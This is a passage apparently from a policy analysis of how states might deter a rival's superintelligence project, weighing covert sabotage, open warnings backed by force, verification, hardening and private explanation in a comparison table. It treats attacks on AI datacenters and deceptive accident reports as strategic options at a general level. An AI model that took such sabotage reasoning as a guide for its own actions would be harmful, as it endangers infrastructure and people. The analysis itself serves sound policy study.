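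A saboteur could exploit this by reporting its own attack as an accident. If it did so half the time, the victim would be 66 percent sure that a state was responsible when it received no report, and still 36 percent sure when it received one. False reports would also make real warnings harder to believe. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A company that expected its incident reports to help foreign saboteurs would report as little as possible, so it might be better for governments to discuss sabotage through a separate channel.

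### The five options compared

Italics in the table mark judgements that rest at least partly on real cases or measurements. The others rest on argument.

| Option | Clarity of message | Need for attribution | Evidence required | Risk of open conflict | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage first | *Low unless the attacker explains itself* | None for delay, but needed for a demand | Little, because attacks are cheap | Low at first, higher after discovery | *Hidden interference can last for weeks*, but the delay is uncertain |
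| Open warning, then force | High | None, since the enforcer identifies itself | Proof of a run or chip cluster above the limit | Low if states obey, high if they refuse | Bans large runs; *strikes can close a site for months* |
| Verification first | High | None while both sides cooperate | Inspectors' findings, *which companies may restrict* | Low until somebody cheats | A pause without damage |
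| Hardening or resilience | High about retaliation, low about progress if projects are hidden | Essential for retaliation, not for resilience | Proof of an attack, none about the rival's project | Disputed | Work continues; *redundancy shortens interruptions* |
| Covert sabotage with a private explanation | *Moderate to high* | The attacker supplies it | More than for silent sabotage | Lower than after a public claim, but retaliation remains possible | Delay, with a chance that the rival stops |

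The evidence behind the italicised judgements is indirect. The judgement about hidden interference comes from ByteDance's dispute with its former intern, and the one about closed sites from Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters. Meta measured how redundancy shortened interruptions caused by faulty hardware, not by an enemy. The messages about Volt Typhoon concerned Taiwan. The risk of open conflict matters most in choosing between these policies, but that column has no italics because no state is known to have tried any of them against a rival's superintelligence project.

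A government can combine some of the options. The MIRI draft combines open warning with verification, and a private channel would be useful under any of the five. Hardening is more difficult to combine with MAIM. Mueller observes that a state can't maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. If a government stays vulnerable while it waits for inspections and then fails to get them, it will have to start hardening after its rival has had years to find the weak points.
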